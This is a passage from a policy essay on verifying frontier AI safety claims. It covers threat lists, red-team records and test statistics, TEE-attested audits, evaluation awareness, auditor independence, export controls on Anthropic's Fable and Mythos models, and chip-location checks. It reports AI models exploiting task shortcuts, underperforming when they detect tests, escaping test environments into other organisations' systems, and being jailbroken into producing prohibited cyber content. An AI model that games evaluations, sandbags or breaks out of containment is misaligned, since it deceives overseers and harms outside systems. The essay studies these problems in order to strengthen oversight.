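Any fixed list will leave out threats that nobody has thought of yet. Singer and colleagues describe this as a dilemma for policymakers, who may entrench ineffective rules if they act early and leave people exposed if they wait. They note that risks still hypothetical when California passed SB 53 in 2025 were documented problems a year later. Models had found and exploited unknown software flaws and accessed outside databases without permission. California's list did anticipate that kind of threat, since it includes unsupervised cyberattacks.

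Version numbers would let the list change without making old records misleading. If the maintainers added an entry on manipulation, version 1.0 would become 1.1. Model M's record would then show manipulation as "not tested", so nobody could mistake a missing result for a pass. If they changed the definition of an existing threat, the list would become version 2.0, and a regulator would know not to compare results from before and after the change.

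The list should also include a category for serious findings that fit no existing entry. If a tester reported one, the maintainers would have to create an entry for it or explain why they hadn't. Because an empty category could mean either that testers found nothing or that they never looked, developers should also have to state how much time testers spent exploring the model without a fixed list of questions.

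The EU Code already has something similar. Besides the four specified risks, companies must look for others in five broad areas: public health, safety, public security, fundamental rights and society as a whole. Its appendix lists 14 capabilities, 10 tendencies and 13 circumstances that could create risk, such as the ability to evade human oversight or a tendency to collude with other models. A speaker in FAR.AI's talk *The EU Code of Practice* called these lists the best he had seen. New entries could also come from experience after release. In July 2026, the AI Office and the Code's signatories discussed how information on real-world use could inform risk assessment, according to CADE's *EU GPAI taskforce discusses systemic risks and copyright transparency*.

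If the taxonomy changes often, companies have less time to build tests and regulators can't compare models over time. Chang and colleagues avoid some of this problem by listing attackers' goals and techniques but not the exact procedures, which are numerous and change quickly. A list of severe harms could likewise keep its threat definitions stable, while evaluators replace a separate set of tests more often.

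### Training to the list

Once developers know what a regulator will test, they can train their models to do well on those tests. This is partly desirable, because training Model M to refuse help with every listed threat makes it safer in those respects. But its developer may then neglect unlisted threats, or the model may refuse the exact wording in the test and answer a paraphrase.

Developers benefit when their models score low on tests of dangerous capabilities. A developer could train its model to fail, or make little effort to get the best performance out of it. The model might also do badly on purpose. The EU Code's definition of deception includes a model that detects a test and underperforms. A public list of threats makes the tests easier for both the developer and the model to predict.

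The usual solution is to publish the threats and keep the test questions secret. Anybody could read entry CY-1, but only the evaluators would know how the simulated network was set up. The Code recommends keeping test data out of training and respecting "canary strings", unusual pieces of text that test authors put in their files so that developers can find the files and remove them from training data. Neither precaution stops a developer that wants to cheat. Cheating would be harder if outside evaluators changed the tests for every model, but the results would be less comparable.

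### Harms that countries disagree about

CSIS's *Toward a Federal Framework* describes an emerging consensus on regulating frontier AI, in which American states and other countries require developers to adopt and publish safety frameworks. It is harder to agree on what those frameworks should cover. The EU and the American states have similar governments and rules, yet they differ on manipulation. Countries with less in common would probably find it much harder to agree. A government that censors its critics, for example, could define manipulation broadly enough to include ordinary political argument.

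Even a list that looks neutral can contain national exceptions. The American definitions exclude the lawful activity of the US federal government, so a model that the government lawfully used in a cyberattack on another country wouldn't count as posing a catastrophic risk. No rival state would accept that exception in a treaty.

The best compromise is a short common core with national additions. Biological weapons, cyberattacks and loss of control could go in the core, since all the laws and bills in the comparison include them. The EU could add manipulation in its own annex, and the American states could add unsupervised extortion. A developer that sells Model M worldwide would run the core tests once, then the extra tests for each market. This would save work only if countries agreed on the actors and tests in each core entry as well as the headings.

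### The 50-person and $1 billion cut-offs

Mother Jones objects that the harm thresholds in Anthropic's draft bill are very high. The government couldn't block a model that seemed likely to kill only a few people, and it couldn't act against AI-powered fraud at all. The requirement that the harm come from a single incident excludes even more. If an AI system cheated 100,000 people out of $20,000 each, the losses would total $2 billion but would probably count as 100,000 separate incidents. Neither the New York State Senate's *Responsible AI Safety and Education (RAISE) Act* nor the FRONTIER Act counts a fall in share value as property damage.

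Baker Botts found no incident disclosed by leading laboratories that involved widespread deaths or more than $1 billion in damage, so none has come close to the definitions' limits. The definitions still have some use because they cover foreseeable risks as well as past events, but a regulator relying on them alone would have only predictions to learn from.

A high limit is easier to defend for a severe response such as blocking a model, which affects everyone who uses it. Recording a test result is much less disruptive, so it can start at a lower level. The state laws already make a similar distinction between assessing risks and reporting incidents. A developer must report losing control of a frontier model if one person is injured, although one injury is far below the limit for catastrophic risk. The FRONTIER Act would require a report even if nobody was hurt.

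Another criticism is that lists of severe harms take attention away from problems for which there is better evidence. Hugging Face warned in *EU AI Act: Systemic Risks in the First CoP Draft Comments*, its response to the first draft of the EU Code, that risks more grounded in recent evidence could end up under-resourced. It also thought that some of these risks shouldn't be handled by assessing a model without its context. The second point seems right for harms such as hiring discrimination, which depend heavily on how an employer uses the model. But that is a reason to regulate the employer's use directly, and it doesn't make a test for biological weapons any less useful.

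### Who should maintain the list

California, New York and Illinois each write the list of harms into law, so only their legislatures can change it. The yearly review by California's Department of Technology doesn't have to cover the definition of catastrophic risk. New York's new AI office can recommend changes to any part of the state's law in an annual report starting in 2028, and a similar report is due in Illinois starting in 2029. Even if all three offices recommended adding the same threat, each legislature would have to vote on it separately.

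A regulator could act faster. Under the FRONTIER Act, the new Under Secretary of Commerce would write the minimum requirements for companies' safety frameworks and review them at least once a year. The bill also provides for expert panels on specific catastrophic risks, but they would advise only on licensing the organisations that audit developers. Charlie Bullock of the Institute for Law & AI, a think tank, considers the bill's rulemaking power "very strong" and says that Anthropic's draft has almost none. But according to thezvi's *Leaked Anthropic Draft AI Regulatory Bill Is Unacceptable and Troubling*, he adds that a president who disliked a particular AI company could abuse such powers. For example, a hostile official could write a new taxonomy entry aimed at one company's product.

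Companies know the most about their own models and can revise their frameworks whenever they like. They also have a commercial interest in leaving out threats on which their models do badly. In the same year, one company removed persuasion from its list of threats and another added it, which shows how little a regulator could compare if each developer kept its own list.

Dividing the work would be better. Legislatures should decide how much harm justifies blocking a model, because that is a political choice. A technical body independent of developers could write the entries, publish its reasons for each change and review the unlisted findings. The evaluators would design the secret tests. NIST could fill the technical role in the United States and the AI Office could fill it in the EU, but neither could maintain a common core for both, let alone for China. Governments would need a joint body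 for that, in which each could propose entries but none could delete an entry alone.

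## What a red-team result must record, and who can vouch for it

A regulator who reads only "passed red-teaming" in the third row of Model M's record can't tell whether one employee typed 20 dangerous requests into a chat window or a team of specialists attacked the model for three months without success. The developer could truthfully write those words in either case.

The regulator also cannot tell what the testers were trying to find out. OpenAI's *A shared playbook for trustworthy third party evaluations* (2026) separates tests of what a model can do from tests of how well its safeguards hold. A capability test is reassuring if the model fails at a dangerous task even when testers try to get its best performance, while a safeguard test is reassuring if attacks on the safeguards fail. Model M could therefore pass a safeguard test and still be fully capable of planning a cyberattack.

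### The fields a result needs

A test's setup can greatly change its result. When the UK's AI Security Institute tested AI on simulated computer networks, raising the token budget from 10 million to 100 million improved performance by up to 59 per cent, and performance was still rising at the highest budget. OpenAI recommends reporting a score like this as a lower bound on what the model can do.

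Scoring can matter just as much. METR estimates the length of task a model can complete, measured by how long a human would take. Its first estimate for GPT-5.4 was about 13 hours. Human reviewers then found the model had exploited shortcuts in some tasks, and without those successes the estimate fell to about 6 hours.

*What do model reports say about their ChemBio benchmark evaluations?* (Reed, McCaslin and Righetti, 2025) describes two versions of one test that gave different answers about whether OpenAI's o3 model was better than its older o1. The Virology Capabilities Test asks a model to find problems in laboratory procedures. OpenAI used a version with one correct answer per question, and both models scored 59 per cent. The test's developer, SecureBio, later used a harder version that required the model to pick every correct answer, and o3 scored 44 per cent while o1 scored 35.

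A score also needs something to compare it with. Google DeepMind's report on Gemini 2.5 Pro compared the model only with earlier Gemini models. When Reed and colleagues compared it with human experts, the model beat them on three of six tests and may have matched them on the other three. One of the human scores came from a harder version of the test, so the comparison is rough.

A red-team record needs a separate field for the state of the safeguards. Anthropic's Fable 5.1 and Mythos 5.1 are the same underlying model, according to *Claude Fable 5.1 and Mythos 5.1*, but Fable has extra classifiers that screen for dangerous use. If testers got no harmful answers from Fable, the classifiers might be the only reason, and the result would mean little for Mythos.

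*STREAM (ChemBio)* (McCaslin, Alaga and colleagues, 2025) proposes a checklist of 28 criteria for reporting tests of dangerous capabilities. The table compares it with the details listed in OpenAI's playbook. The entries for Model M are invented and describe a test of its safeguards against CY-1, the cyberattack on critical infrastructure.

| Field | Model M's entry | In STREAM? | In OpenAI's list? |
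|---|---|---|---|
| Exact version | Hash of the weights | Yes | Yes |
| Safeguards | On: refusals, and filters on inputs and outputs | Yes | Yes |
| Tester access and skill | Six professional security testers with ordinary customer accounts | No | Only the kind of attacker the test imitates |
| Time and compute | 240 hours of work, 50 million tokens | Only as part of the testing technique | Yes |
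| Tools given to the model | Running code, but no internet | Only as part of the testing technique | Yes |
| Number of attempts | 300, based on 10 attack ideas | Yes | Yes |
| Scoring rule | Two experts judge whether the answer would help an attacker | Yes | For comparisons between models |
| Baseline | The same testers' results on the developer's previous model | Yes | No |
| Uncertainty | A 95 per cent upper bound on the success rate | Yes | No |

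STREAM has no field for testers' skill because its first version covers only benchmarks (fixed sets of questions) on chemical and biological risks. It leaves out red-teaming and studies of how much a model helps people. Guidance from government institutes has the same gap. The International Network for Advanced AI Measurement, Evaluation and Science includes the EU, the UK and the United States. Its *Automated Evaluation of Large Language Models* (2026) covers only tests that a computer can grade and excludes red-teaming. A regulator that wanted comparable red-team results would have to write part of the standard itself.

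STREAM also grades the report rather than the test, so a company could get full marks for clearly describing a bad test. Reed and colleagues scored three reports from spring 2025, on OpenAI's o3, Anthropic's Claude Opus 4 and Gemini 2.5 Pro. The reports came out before STREAM and were among the most detailed at the time. Of the 23 criteria in the summary, eight were fully met by at least one report, another eight were only partly met by any report, and seven were met by none. No company gave an example question, a full account of how it got the best performance out of its model, or the results that would have changed its conclusion.

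More recent reports are long. Anthropic's system card for Fable 5.1 and Mythos 5.1, its published account of its tests, has more than 200 pages. Anthropic reports that Mythos 5.1 substantially outperforms its Claude Opus 5 model on almost all the cyber tests in the card. An older model is a valid baseline for measuring progress, but a regulator who wants to know how much Mythos would help a criminal group also needs a comparison with people working without it. The card also reports that, because of incidents during cybersecurity tests, Anthropic raised its estimate of the risk of catastrophic harm from misaligned behaviour from "very low" to "low", which a bare "passed" would have hidden.

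### Zero successes in 300 attempts

Suppose all 300 attacks on Model M fail. The true success rate could still be above zero, because the testers might have been unlucky. If each attempt succeeds with probability p, independently of the others, the chance that all 300 fail is (1 − p)³⁰⁰. The 95 per cent upper bound is the value of p at which this would happen only 5 per cent of the time:

(1 − p)³⁰⁰ = 0.05

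p = 1 − 0.05^(1/300) ≈ 1 per cent

If no attempt succeeds, the 95 per cent upper bound on the success rate is about 3 divided by the number of attempts, so 3,000 failures would give a bound of 0.1 per cent. If 6 of 300 attempts succeeded, the best estimate would be 2 per cent, with a 95 per cent interval from about 0.7 to 4.3 per cent. A developer that reports "98 per cent refused" should include that range.

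A success rate of 1 per cent is high if the attacker can keep trying. The chance of at least one success in 500 independent attempts would be

1 − 0.99⁵⁰⁰ ≈ 99 per cent.

To be 95 per cent confident that an attacker has less than a 5 per cent chance of ever succeeding, testers need about 58 times as many failed attempts as the attacker will make. If the attacker will make 10,000 attempts, testers need more than 580,000 failures, which only automated testing could produce. OpenAI suggests also reporting the expected cost of each success. At a 1 per cent success rate and $20 per attempt, a success costs about $2,000, which the criminal group in CY-1 could easily afford.

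All these figures assume independent attempts, but Model M's testers based their 300 attempts on only 10 ideas, with 30 versions of each. If the versions of an idea always succeed or fail together, the testers have in effect made 10 attempts, and the upper bound on the share of ideas that would work is 1 − 0.05^(1/10), or about 26 per cent.

Real attackers also learn from each refusal, keep whatever partly worked and share it. The chance of success therefore changes between attempts, and it can approach 100 per cent for anyone who knows a reliable method. The UK institute's expert testers found a single method that made GPT-5.5 produce prohibited cyber content across the malicious requests OpenAI had supplied, and they built software to apply it automatically. A thousand failed attempts with simpler methods would not have ruled out such a method.

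For human red-teaming, it is more useful to record how many expert hours the testers needed to find a reusable method, or how long they searched if they never found one. A regulator can compare 240 fruitless hours with the effort a real attacker would probably make, even though nobody can convert those hours into a probability.

Capability tests also suffer from small samples. The trigger in CY-1 is that teams using the model succeed at least twice as often as teams without it. If 4 of 20 teams succeeded with Model M and 1 of 20 without it, the result would meet the trigger. But even if the model made no difference, a gap at least that large, in one direction or the other, would arise by chance about a third of the time. The regulator should decide before the test whether to act on such weak evidence or pay for more teams.

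### Attestable Audits

Even a complete record could be false. Schnabl, Hugenroth and colleagues (2025), in *Attestable Audits*, describe a way to tie a test score to one particular model. The developer doesn't have to show anyone its weights, and the auditor doesn't have to show the developer its questions. The test runs inside a trusted execution environment (TEE), the isolated part of a processor that can sign a statement about the software it ran:

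1. The auditor and the regulator agree on the test program and questions.
2. The TEE starts up, creates an encryption key, and signs a statement identifying its software and the key.
3. The developer and the auditor check this statement. The developer encrypts the model and the auditor encrypts the test, so that only the TEE can open them.
4. The TEE runs the test and produces a single overall score.
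5. The TEE signs a statement containing the score and the hashes of the model, the test program and the questions, and publishes it in a public log.
6. After release, a user can send questions to a model running in another TEE, which checks the model's hash against the log. Each answer comes with a signed statement that it came from the audited model.

The last step prevents a developer from having one model tested and quietly serving another.

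The prototype was slow and expensive. Schnabl and colleagues ran Llama 3.1 8B, a small open model, on ordinary processors in Amazon's cloud, with 500 prompts for each of three tests. The prototype produced 1.84 tokens per second, compared with 202 on a graphics chip. They give its cost as 21.7 times that of the graphics chip, but their prices imply about 48 times, because 100,000 tokens cost $5.80 in the TEE and $0.12 on the graphics chip. The 21.7 figure matches the cost of running the same number of tokens on a similar processor without a TEE, $2.61.

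Newer hardware should remove most of this overhead. Schnabl and colleagues expect a slowdown of about five times on graphics chips with built-in TEEs. Asad and Grunseid's later tests on such chips suggest it could be much smaller. Their machine would also have had enough memory for Model M.

Memory limits also forced Schnabl and colleagues to compress the model by storing each parameter in 4 bits. The compressed model scored 51.4 per cent on a general-knowledge test, compared with 58.9 per cent for the full model. A TEE can attest that the compressed model came from the full one, but not that the two behave alike. A drop of this size on a test of dangerous capabilities could make a model look safer than the version on sale is.

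In the prototype, everyone had to trust Amazon as the maker of the hardware. Running the same test on TEEs from several manufacturers would let each party choose which manufacturer's signature to trust, but a flaw in any one TEE could leak the weights or the questions. The method also works only for tests that a program can run, which excludes red-teaming by human experts who change their approach after every refusal.

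A valid signature is not evidence that the test was good. If the auditor and regulator had agreed on 500 easy questions, the TEE would still sign the score.

### Models that recognise tests

A signed score is also misleading if the model behaves differently in tests than in normal use. Evaluation awareness is a model's ability to recognise that it is being tested. In *EvalDetectBench* (2026), 12 models judged whether transcripts came from tests or real use, and the frontier models did much better than chance. Four open-source models scored between 0.78 and 0.81 on a scale where 0.5 is guessing and 1 is perfect.

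Models sometimes write in their reasoning that they suspect they are being tested. Claude Opus 4.7 did so in roughly 9 per cent of transcripts in one alignment test, according to *The Evaluation Differential* (2026). The rate can be much higher. Apollo Research, which tests models for deception, let GPT-5.5 learn that high scores might block its release or lead to retraining that removed the skill, giving it a reason to underperform. The model showed clear signs of awareness that it was being tested in 52 per cent of these samples and in none of the comparison samples. It still answered almost every question correctly, so Apollo found little evidence that it was underperforming on purpose.

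The evidence is mixed on whether models behave differently when they are aware of being tested. *Disentangling Verbalized Evaluation Awareness and Refusal through Neuron-Level Intervention* (2026) cites studies linking models' spontaneous remarks about being tested with more refusals and inflated safety scores. *Towards Understanding Specification Gaming in Reasoning Models* (2026) recounts that when Anthropic suppressed this awareness inside Claude Sonnet 4.5, the model became more likely in some cases to misbehave when tempted. But *A Model Organism for Studying Unverbalized Evaluation Awareness* (2026) cites an experiment in which adding or removing such remarks had at most small effects on the answers of open-weight models. That experiment changed only what the models wrote, so it doesn't rule out an effect from unstated awareness. Anthropic found that Claude Sonnet 5 mentioned tests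 significantly more often than earlier models, with only modest effects on its behaviour so far.

A model that suspects a safeguard test may refuse more often, and one that suspects a capability test may deliberately do badly. Either would make the model look safer. Training can add to this problem. When OpenAI and Apollo trained models against covert misbehaviour, the misbehaviour fell, but the models also became more aware of their situation, so some of the improvement may have come from noticing the tests.

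Suppose 52 per cent of Model M's 300 transcripts contained signs that the model knew it was being tested. If the regulator discarded those transcripts, 144 failed attempts would remain, and the upper bound on the success rate would rise from 1 per cent to about 2 per cent. Even that bound would be too low if the model recognised some tests without mentioning it. The record should therefore include the share of transcripts with signs of awareness and whether the testers could read the model's reasoning. OpenAI has given METR and Apollo access to its models' reasoning for this purpose since GPT-5.

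Testers also need the option of reporting no valid result, because a TEE would sign a model's scores even if the model had recognised the tests. Anthropic withheld the full results of one set of tests on Claude Haiku 4.5 because the model had recognised them so often, according to a passage from its report quoted by Willison (2025). *Evaluation Awareness in Language Models* (2026) describes an outside evaluator that declined to assess a frontier model's alignment for the same reason.

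### Developer, government institute or paid auditor

The developer can test its model earliest, but it also profits from a good result. McCaslin and colleagues point to Volkswagen, which manipulated emissions tests of its diesel cars. Anthropic accepts that self-assessment isn't enough. Its *Advanced AI Framework* (2026) proposes that developers test their own models and also engage at least one independent evaluator, though it acknowledges that a mature industry of such evaluators doesn't exist yet.

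A government institute doesn't depend on the developer's fees and can use classified information about threats. OpenAI's *Helping build shared standards for advanced AI* says that testing by the American and British institutes led to concrete improvements in the company's systems. The main drawback is secrecy. A classified result may help officials, but nobody outside government can check how they got it. President Trump's June 2026 order provides for classified benchmarking and up to 30 days of voluntary government access before release, according to Skadden's *New AI Executive Order Calls for Frontier Model Security* (2026). Two months later, Fortune's *Washington is keeping its AI rulebook private* (2026) reported that the review framework was still unpublished and that companies with open-weight models didn't know whether they could submit them.

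The value of a paid auditor depends on what the auditor has to examine and who chooses the auditor. Current rules and proposals differ on both:

| Source of the duty | What the outsider examines | Payment and independence | What happens to the findings |
|---|---|---|---|
| Illinois law, from 2028 | Whether the developer follows the law's rules on risk frameworks and reports | Developer pays, but the fee can't depend on the result and neither side may have a financial interest in the other | Lead auditor signs a report, and the developer publishes a redacted copy |
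| AEGIS Act (draft) | The developer and its frontier models | Developer may pay, if the fee doesn't depend on the result | Evaluator reports imminent danger to the Commerce Department within 72 hours |
| FRONTIER Act (bill) | Whether a very large developer reduces catastrophic risk to an acceptable level | Government licenses the evaluators, and Congress gets a yearly report on their independence | Evaluator refers imminent danger to the Secretary of Commerce within 72 hours |
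| White House Accord (voluntary) | Whether the company's internal controls work | "Independent", with no further rules | Auditor reports to a committee of the company's board |

The Illinois General Assembly's text requires an audit only of compliance, so the auditor doesn't have to test a model. If Model M were large enough for the law to apply, an auditor could correctly certify that its developer had followed its own framework, even if that framework called for weak tests. The auditor can still catch a misleading summary, because the developer must provide unredacted versions of everything it published under the Act.

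The draft AEGIS Act would have both the company and outsiders evaluate the models. CNA reports that the outside evaluators would register with the Commerce Department. Anthropic's framework, on which the draft builds, would give them access to the developer's most capable models and a published review in which they could disagree with the developer's conclusions.

An auditor who wants to be hired again next year is under pressure to be lenient, even if fees that depend on the result are banned. Anthropic calls this danger "evaluator shopping" and suggests that a government agency rate evaluators and assign the best ones to developers at random, particularly in high-stakes cases, with their pay coming from a common industry fund. Random assignment seems the most important of these safeguards, because evaluators would gain no extra business by being lenient. Illinois, however, lets each developer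 choose its own auditor.

The Accord has the earliest deadline and the least detail. CNA's *US administration officials met with signers of AI accord on Thursday* (2026) reports that the companies' board committees will aim to meet by the end of January, a month after the deadline for hiring the auditors. Infosecurity Magazine's *Trump, Six AI Giants Sign 'Super Intelligence' Safety Accord* reports that President Trump called the Accord morally binding. National Law Review's *Trump’s AI Accord* says it carries no penalties and sets no detailed technical standards for the auditors' tests. An auditor could meet its terms either by confirming that a monitoring system was switched on or by spending months trying to defeat it.

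For Model M, a TEE could sign the automated scores, independent experts could sign the account of their own attacks, and an auditor could check that the published summary matches both. The developer would still sign the whole entry, so that it remains legally responsible for any omissions.

### Keeping dangerous findings confidential

A full account of a successful attack on Model M would help the next attacker. McCaslin and colleagues recommend that developers leave sensitive details out of the public report and give them to an independent body, such as a government institute, which adds a statement to the report. According to UK AISI's summary, the Canadian AI Safety Institute's *What information should AI evaluators share?* similarly says that evaluators should be as open as possible about their aims and methods but withhold dangerous datasets and details of how they got past safeguards.

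Most of the fields reveal little to an attacker. Model M's developer could publish the number of attempts, the testers' skill and the scoring rule, and keep the prompts and transcripts in a sealed file. It could also publish a hash of that file. Reed and colleagues argue that publishing one example question, partly redacted if necessary, would help readers judge even a private test.

Confidentiality can also protect the developer from criticism. Illinois lets a developer make auditors work on its premises and allows it to restrict their notes and copies. An auditor who left without notes would find it hard to defend a critical finding later. The state also exempts the unredacted report and the auditor's working papers from freedom-of-information requests. Anthropic's proposal is better on this point. It would forbid evaluators to disclose trade secrets or security-sensitive information but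 leave them generally free to publish anything else, including how the developer behaved during the review.

Testers have to keep the model contained as well as keep the paperwork secure. Anthropic has disclosed four cases in which Claude models got onto the internet from test environments and entered other organisations' systems without permission. Anthropic's framework would require outside evaluators to have security that matches the danger, especially if they test models with the safeguards reduced or removed.

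### When a result expires

A signed result applies to one exact set of weights, but a hash of the weights doesn't cover safeguards that run outside the model. Anthropic published its *System Card* (2026) for Claude Fable 5 and Mythos 5 on 9 June and revised it two days later. According to its list of changes, the first version described an initial form of one set of safeguards that the company had since updated, so a test of the original safeguards would already have been out of date.

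Existing rules mostly concern when a developer has to publish a new report. Illinois lets large developers decide how much change makes a model "substantially modified". The FRONTIER Act would have the new Under Secretary of Commerce set criteria within 180 days, according to the Office of Rep. Trahan. Anthropic would require a new system card when a model is materially more capable than its predecessors or has materially weaker safeguards than a comparable one. None of these rules settles which of the old test results remain valid. A compute regime could use a rule like this:

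| Change | Capability results | Safeguard results |
|---|---|---|
| New weights, including from fine-tuning | Lapse, unless the developer justifies reusing them | Lapse, unless the developer justifies reusing them |
| New or weaker safeguards | Stand, if testers had switched the safeguards off | Lapse |
| New tools, or a much larger budget for each task | Lapse | Lapse if the change gives attackers new options |
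| Somebody publishes a new method of attack | Stand | Lapse until testers have tried it |
| Six months without any change | Repeat a sample | Repeat a sample |

The six-month limit is arbitrary, though it matches how often Anthropic thinks developers should publish risk reports. Some limit is necessary because testers and attackers get better at using even an unchanged model. If performance was still rising at 100 million tokens, the result can't rule out what somebody might do next year with a billion.

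Model M's developer can now complete the third row. The result comes from the invented safeguard test, and the cautious upper bound comes first:

| Field | Entry |
|---|---|
| Red-team results | CY-1, safeguards on: no successes in 300 attempts. 95 per cent upper bound: 26 per cent of attack ideas, or 1 per cent of attempts if independent. Six professional testers, 240 hours. Signs of test awareness in 156 transcripts. CY-1 capability test: not yet run. Signed by the developer and an independent evaluator. Expires after six months, or sooner if the weights, safeguards or tools change or a new attack appears. |

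## Declaring where and for what a model may be used

A developer that declares Model M "available only in the United States" could be claiming that the weights stay on American computers, that inference runs on American chips, that the users are in the United States, or that nobody abroad owns or controls those users. One of these claims can be true while another is false, and each needs different evidence.

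### One customer and four answers

Suppose a software firm incorporated in Delaware uses Model M through an American cloud company. The firm's staff and the cloud company's chips are all in Virginia, but a company headquartered in China owns 60 per cent of the firm.

| Claim | Answer for this firm | Evidence a verifier could use |
|---|---|---|
| Location of the weights | Virginia | The cloud company's storage records |
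| Location of inference | Virginia | The location of the chips |
| Location of the user | Virginia | Billing and network addresses |
| Ownership of the user | 60 per cent Chinese | Company registers and ownership documents |

The firm in Virginia could use the model under a rule based on location, but not under one based on ownership. Anthropic switched from the first kind of rule to the second in September 2025. Its earlier terms barred use in certain countries, including China, but companies from those countries kept getting access through subsidiaries elsewhere, according to Anthropic's *Updating restrictions of sales to unsupported regions* (2025). The new terms would exclude the firm because they bar any organisation more than 50 per cent owned, directly or indirectly, by companies headquartered in those countries, wherever it operates.

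An ownership rule also has to define how to count indirect ownership. If the Chinese company owned 60 per cent of a holding company that owned 60 per cent of the firm, it would have a majority at each step, but multiplying the shares gives only 36 per cent. Anthropic's terms also cover other ownership structures that amount to control, so they would probably still exclude the firm. A verifier given only the 50 per cent threshold could multiply the shares and conclude that the firm is allowed.

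The US Commerce Department bases some restrictions on where a customer is headquartered. In November 2026 it issued a rule to stop Chinese AI developers from renting restricted chips in other countries, Lau and colleagues report. *US Congress Eyes Defense Bill to Curb AI Chip Exports to China* (Kasanmascheff, 2026) reports that some overseas data centres now need a licence if they supply significant computing power to companies headquartered in China. Those provisions wouldn't affect the firm in Virginia, because its cloud company's chips are in the United States.

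### The June 2026 controls on Fable 5 and Mythos 5

Anthropic released Claude Fable 5 and Claude Mythos 5 on 9 June 2026. Both are the same model, but Mythos has fewer safeguards. Fable was available to the public, while Mythos went to a small group of partners for defensive cybersecurity. Three days after the release, Commerce Secretary Howard Lutnick sent the company a letter, and by that night nobody could use either model.

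Lutnick's letter required Anthropic to apply for a licence before exporting or transferring the models "to any destination worldwide or to any 'foreign person' wherever located", according to the Bloomberg report *Lutnick's letter to Anthropic warned of curbs on top AI models* (News Times, 2026). As Harvard Law Review's *Is Access to Fable an Export?* points out, the letter therefore restricted access by both territory and citizenship. Under the export regulations, a foreign person is anyone who is neither a citizen nor a lawful resident of the United States, or an organisation that isn't incorporated there.

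| User | Did the letter require a licence? |
|---|---|
| US citizen in Chicago | No |
| US citizen in Paris | Apparently, because of the destination |
| Canadian visiting San Francisco | Yes, as a foreign person |
| Canadian with permanent US residence, in San Francisco | No |
| The Chinese-owned firm in Virginia | Not for the company, but for any staff who are foreign persons |

Anthropic's *Statement on the US government directive to suspend access to Fable 5* (2026) describes the order as covering "any foreign national", which is slightly too broad because it would include permanent residents. As the last row shows, the letter as worded affected a hospital in Toronto more than a Chinese-owned company in Virginia, even though Lutnick cited a regulation about military intelligence in countries such as China and Russia.

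A foreign person needed a licence wherever the chips were, so a Canadian visiting San Francisco needed one even if the chip was also in the city. Export lawyers call this a "deemed export", and Tech Policy Press' *Commerce Eased Its Block on Anthropic's Mythos But Major Questions Remain* explains that it can happen when both the model and the user are in the United States.

The letter still allowed Anthropic to serve Americans in the United States. But the order took effect immediately and the company had no reliable way to check nationality in real time, so it suspended access for everyone, according to Anthropic's *Redeploying Fable 5* (2026).

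On 26 June, Lutnick exempted approved organisations listed in an annex to a new letter, which Axios' *Commerce Department greenlights limited return of Anthropic's Mythos* (2026) quotes. The exemption also covered their foreign employees and Anthropic's own, but it applied only to Mythos 5, according to Mayer Brown's *Commerce Department Extends Export Controls to Advanced AI Models* (2026). Mythos 5, the version with fewer safeguards, thus returned first. One practical advantage was that Anthropic could check a short list of known organisations, whereas Fable had hundreds of millions of users.

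The department lifted the controls on both models on 30 June. In return, Anthropic agreed to look for security risks, work with the government on future releases and report malicious activity, according to a letter quoted in The Indian Express' *Anthropic set to restore Fable 5 and Mythos 5* (2026).

The department's power to do this is doubtful. Mayer Brown notes that the department had issued three opinions, in 2009, 2011 and 2014, that using software remotely is not an export if the user receives no technology or source code. Harvard Law Review makes a similar argument about Fable, whose users see answers but never the weights. The department could reply that users can distil a model from its answers, but its rules don't treat giving a foreigner in the United States a program's executable code as an export, even though a skilled engineer can sometimes reconstruct the source code from it.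 A customer with employees in Canada sued on 23 June. The House has passed the Remote Access Security Act, which would let the department license remote access to controlled equipment. This suggests that many legislators think it lacks a similar power now.

Outsiders also had trouble examining the order because the government sent it privately to one company. Six days later, members of Congress had to piece together its legal basis from public accounts and conversations with experts, according to the Office of Rep. Liccardo's *Letter to Commerce Department on Frontier Model Export Controls* (2026). A verifier would need to read the limits in such an order before attesting that a company complied with them.

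### Inspections and chip registries

Verifiers have better tools for locating chips than for establishing users' nationality. *Near-Term Verification Methods for AI Chip Exports* (Avellar and Grunewald, 2026) rates on-site inspections as highly effective but intrusive and expensive. Inspectors check the serial numbers of a random sample of chips against those on record.

Serial numbers are easy to fake, though. A 2026 indictment alleges that three men connected with the server maker Super Micro conspired to smuggle chips to China, and that the scheme used non-working replica servers with copied labels and serial-number stickers to fool inspectors. One defendant allegedly posed as an assistant from a local law firm during the inspection. Avellar and Grunewald recommend that inspectors confirm people's credentials and check that the machines work. They rate video inspections lower, because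 an operator could stage the scene or generate it with AI. They also suggest asking, at short notice, for the return of randomly chosen chips, which a smuggler would struggle to produce.

Inspectors also need to know which chips should be at the site. American export records show how many chips a company has received over time, but usually not what is in the building today. Certain approved data centres must keep inventories and report twice a year, and Avellar and Grunewald suggest extending that duty to others. Such a registry shows only where each chip is supposed to be. *Domestic frontier AI regulation, an IAEA for AI, an NPT for AI* (2025) proposes adding remote location checks to an audited registry, because they are harder to fake than a GPS reading or an internet address.

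### Measuring distance by response time

A remote check works out how far away a chip can be from how quickly it replies. *Hardware-Enabled Mechanisms for Verifying Responsible AI Development* (2025) describes the general method:

1. A "landmark" server in a known place sends the chip a random number.
2. The chip signs the number with a secret key and returns it.
3. The server checks the signature and measures how long the reply took.
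4. Other landmarks do the same, and the verifier combines the distances.

Light travels at about 300,000 kilometres per second in a vacuum and two-thirds of that in optical fibre, or 200 kilometres per millisecond. If the round trip takes 1 millisecond, the signal has covered at most 200 kilometres in both directions together. The chip can be no more than half that distance away:

r = ½ × 0.001 s × 200,000 km/s = 100 km

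The true distance is usually shorter, because cables rarely run straight and the chip needs time to sign. Each millisecond spent on signing adds 100 kilometres to the radius. A cautious verifier might also allow for a private radio link, which would carry signals at nearly the speed of light and increase the radius for a 1-millisecond reply to 150 kilometres.

*Unprivileged Topology Certificates for Cloud GPU Attestation* (Alpay and Alpay, 2026) tested the principle on rented Nvidia chips, using a public network of measurement devices as landmarks. For one chip, the fastest reply took 0.79 milliseconds, which put the chip within 79 kilometres of the nearest device. Together, 168 devices placed it within 44 kilometres of the provider's stated data centre and ruled out all 11 false locations. Another chip had fewer landmarks nearby, and the result was accurate only to within 270 kilometres.

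These tests timed the network connection to the host computer, not a signed reply from the chip, so a dishonest operator could put a relay near the landmarks and keep the chip in another country. To prevent this, Alpay and Alpay also recorded tiny differences in how quickly each part of a chip reads its memory, and used them as a fingerprint. The fingerprint distinguished two chips every time, but they were different models, so the experiment didn't show that it can distinguish two chips of the same model. A signing key inside the chip is a stronger defence against relays, provided nobody extracts it.

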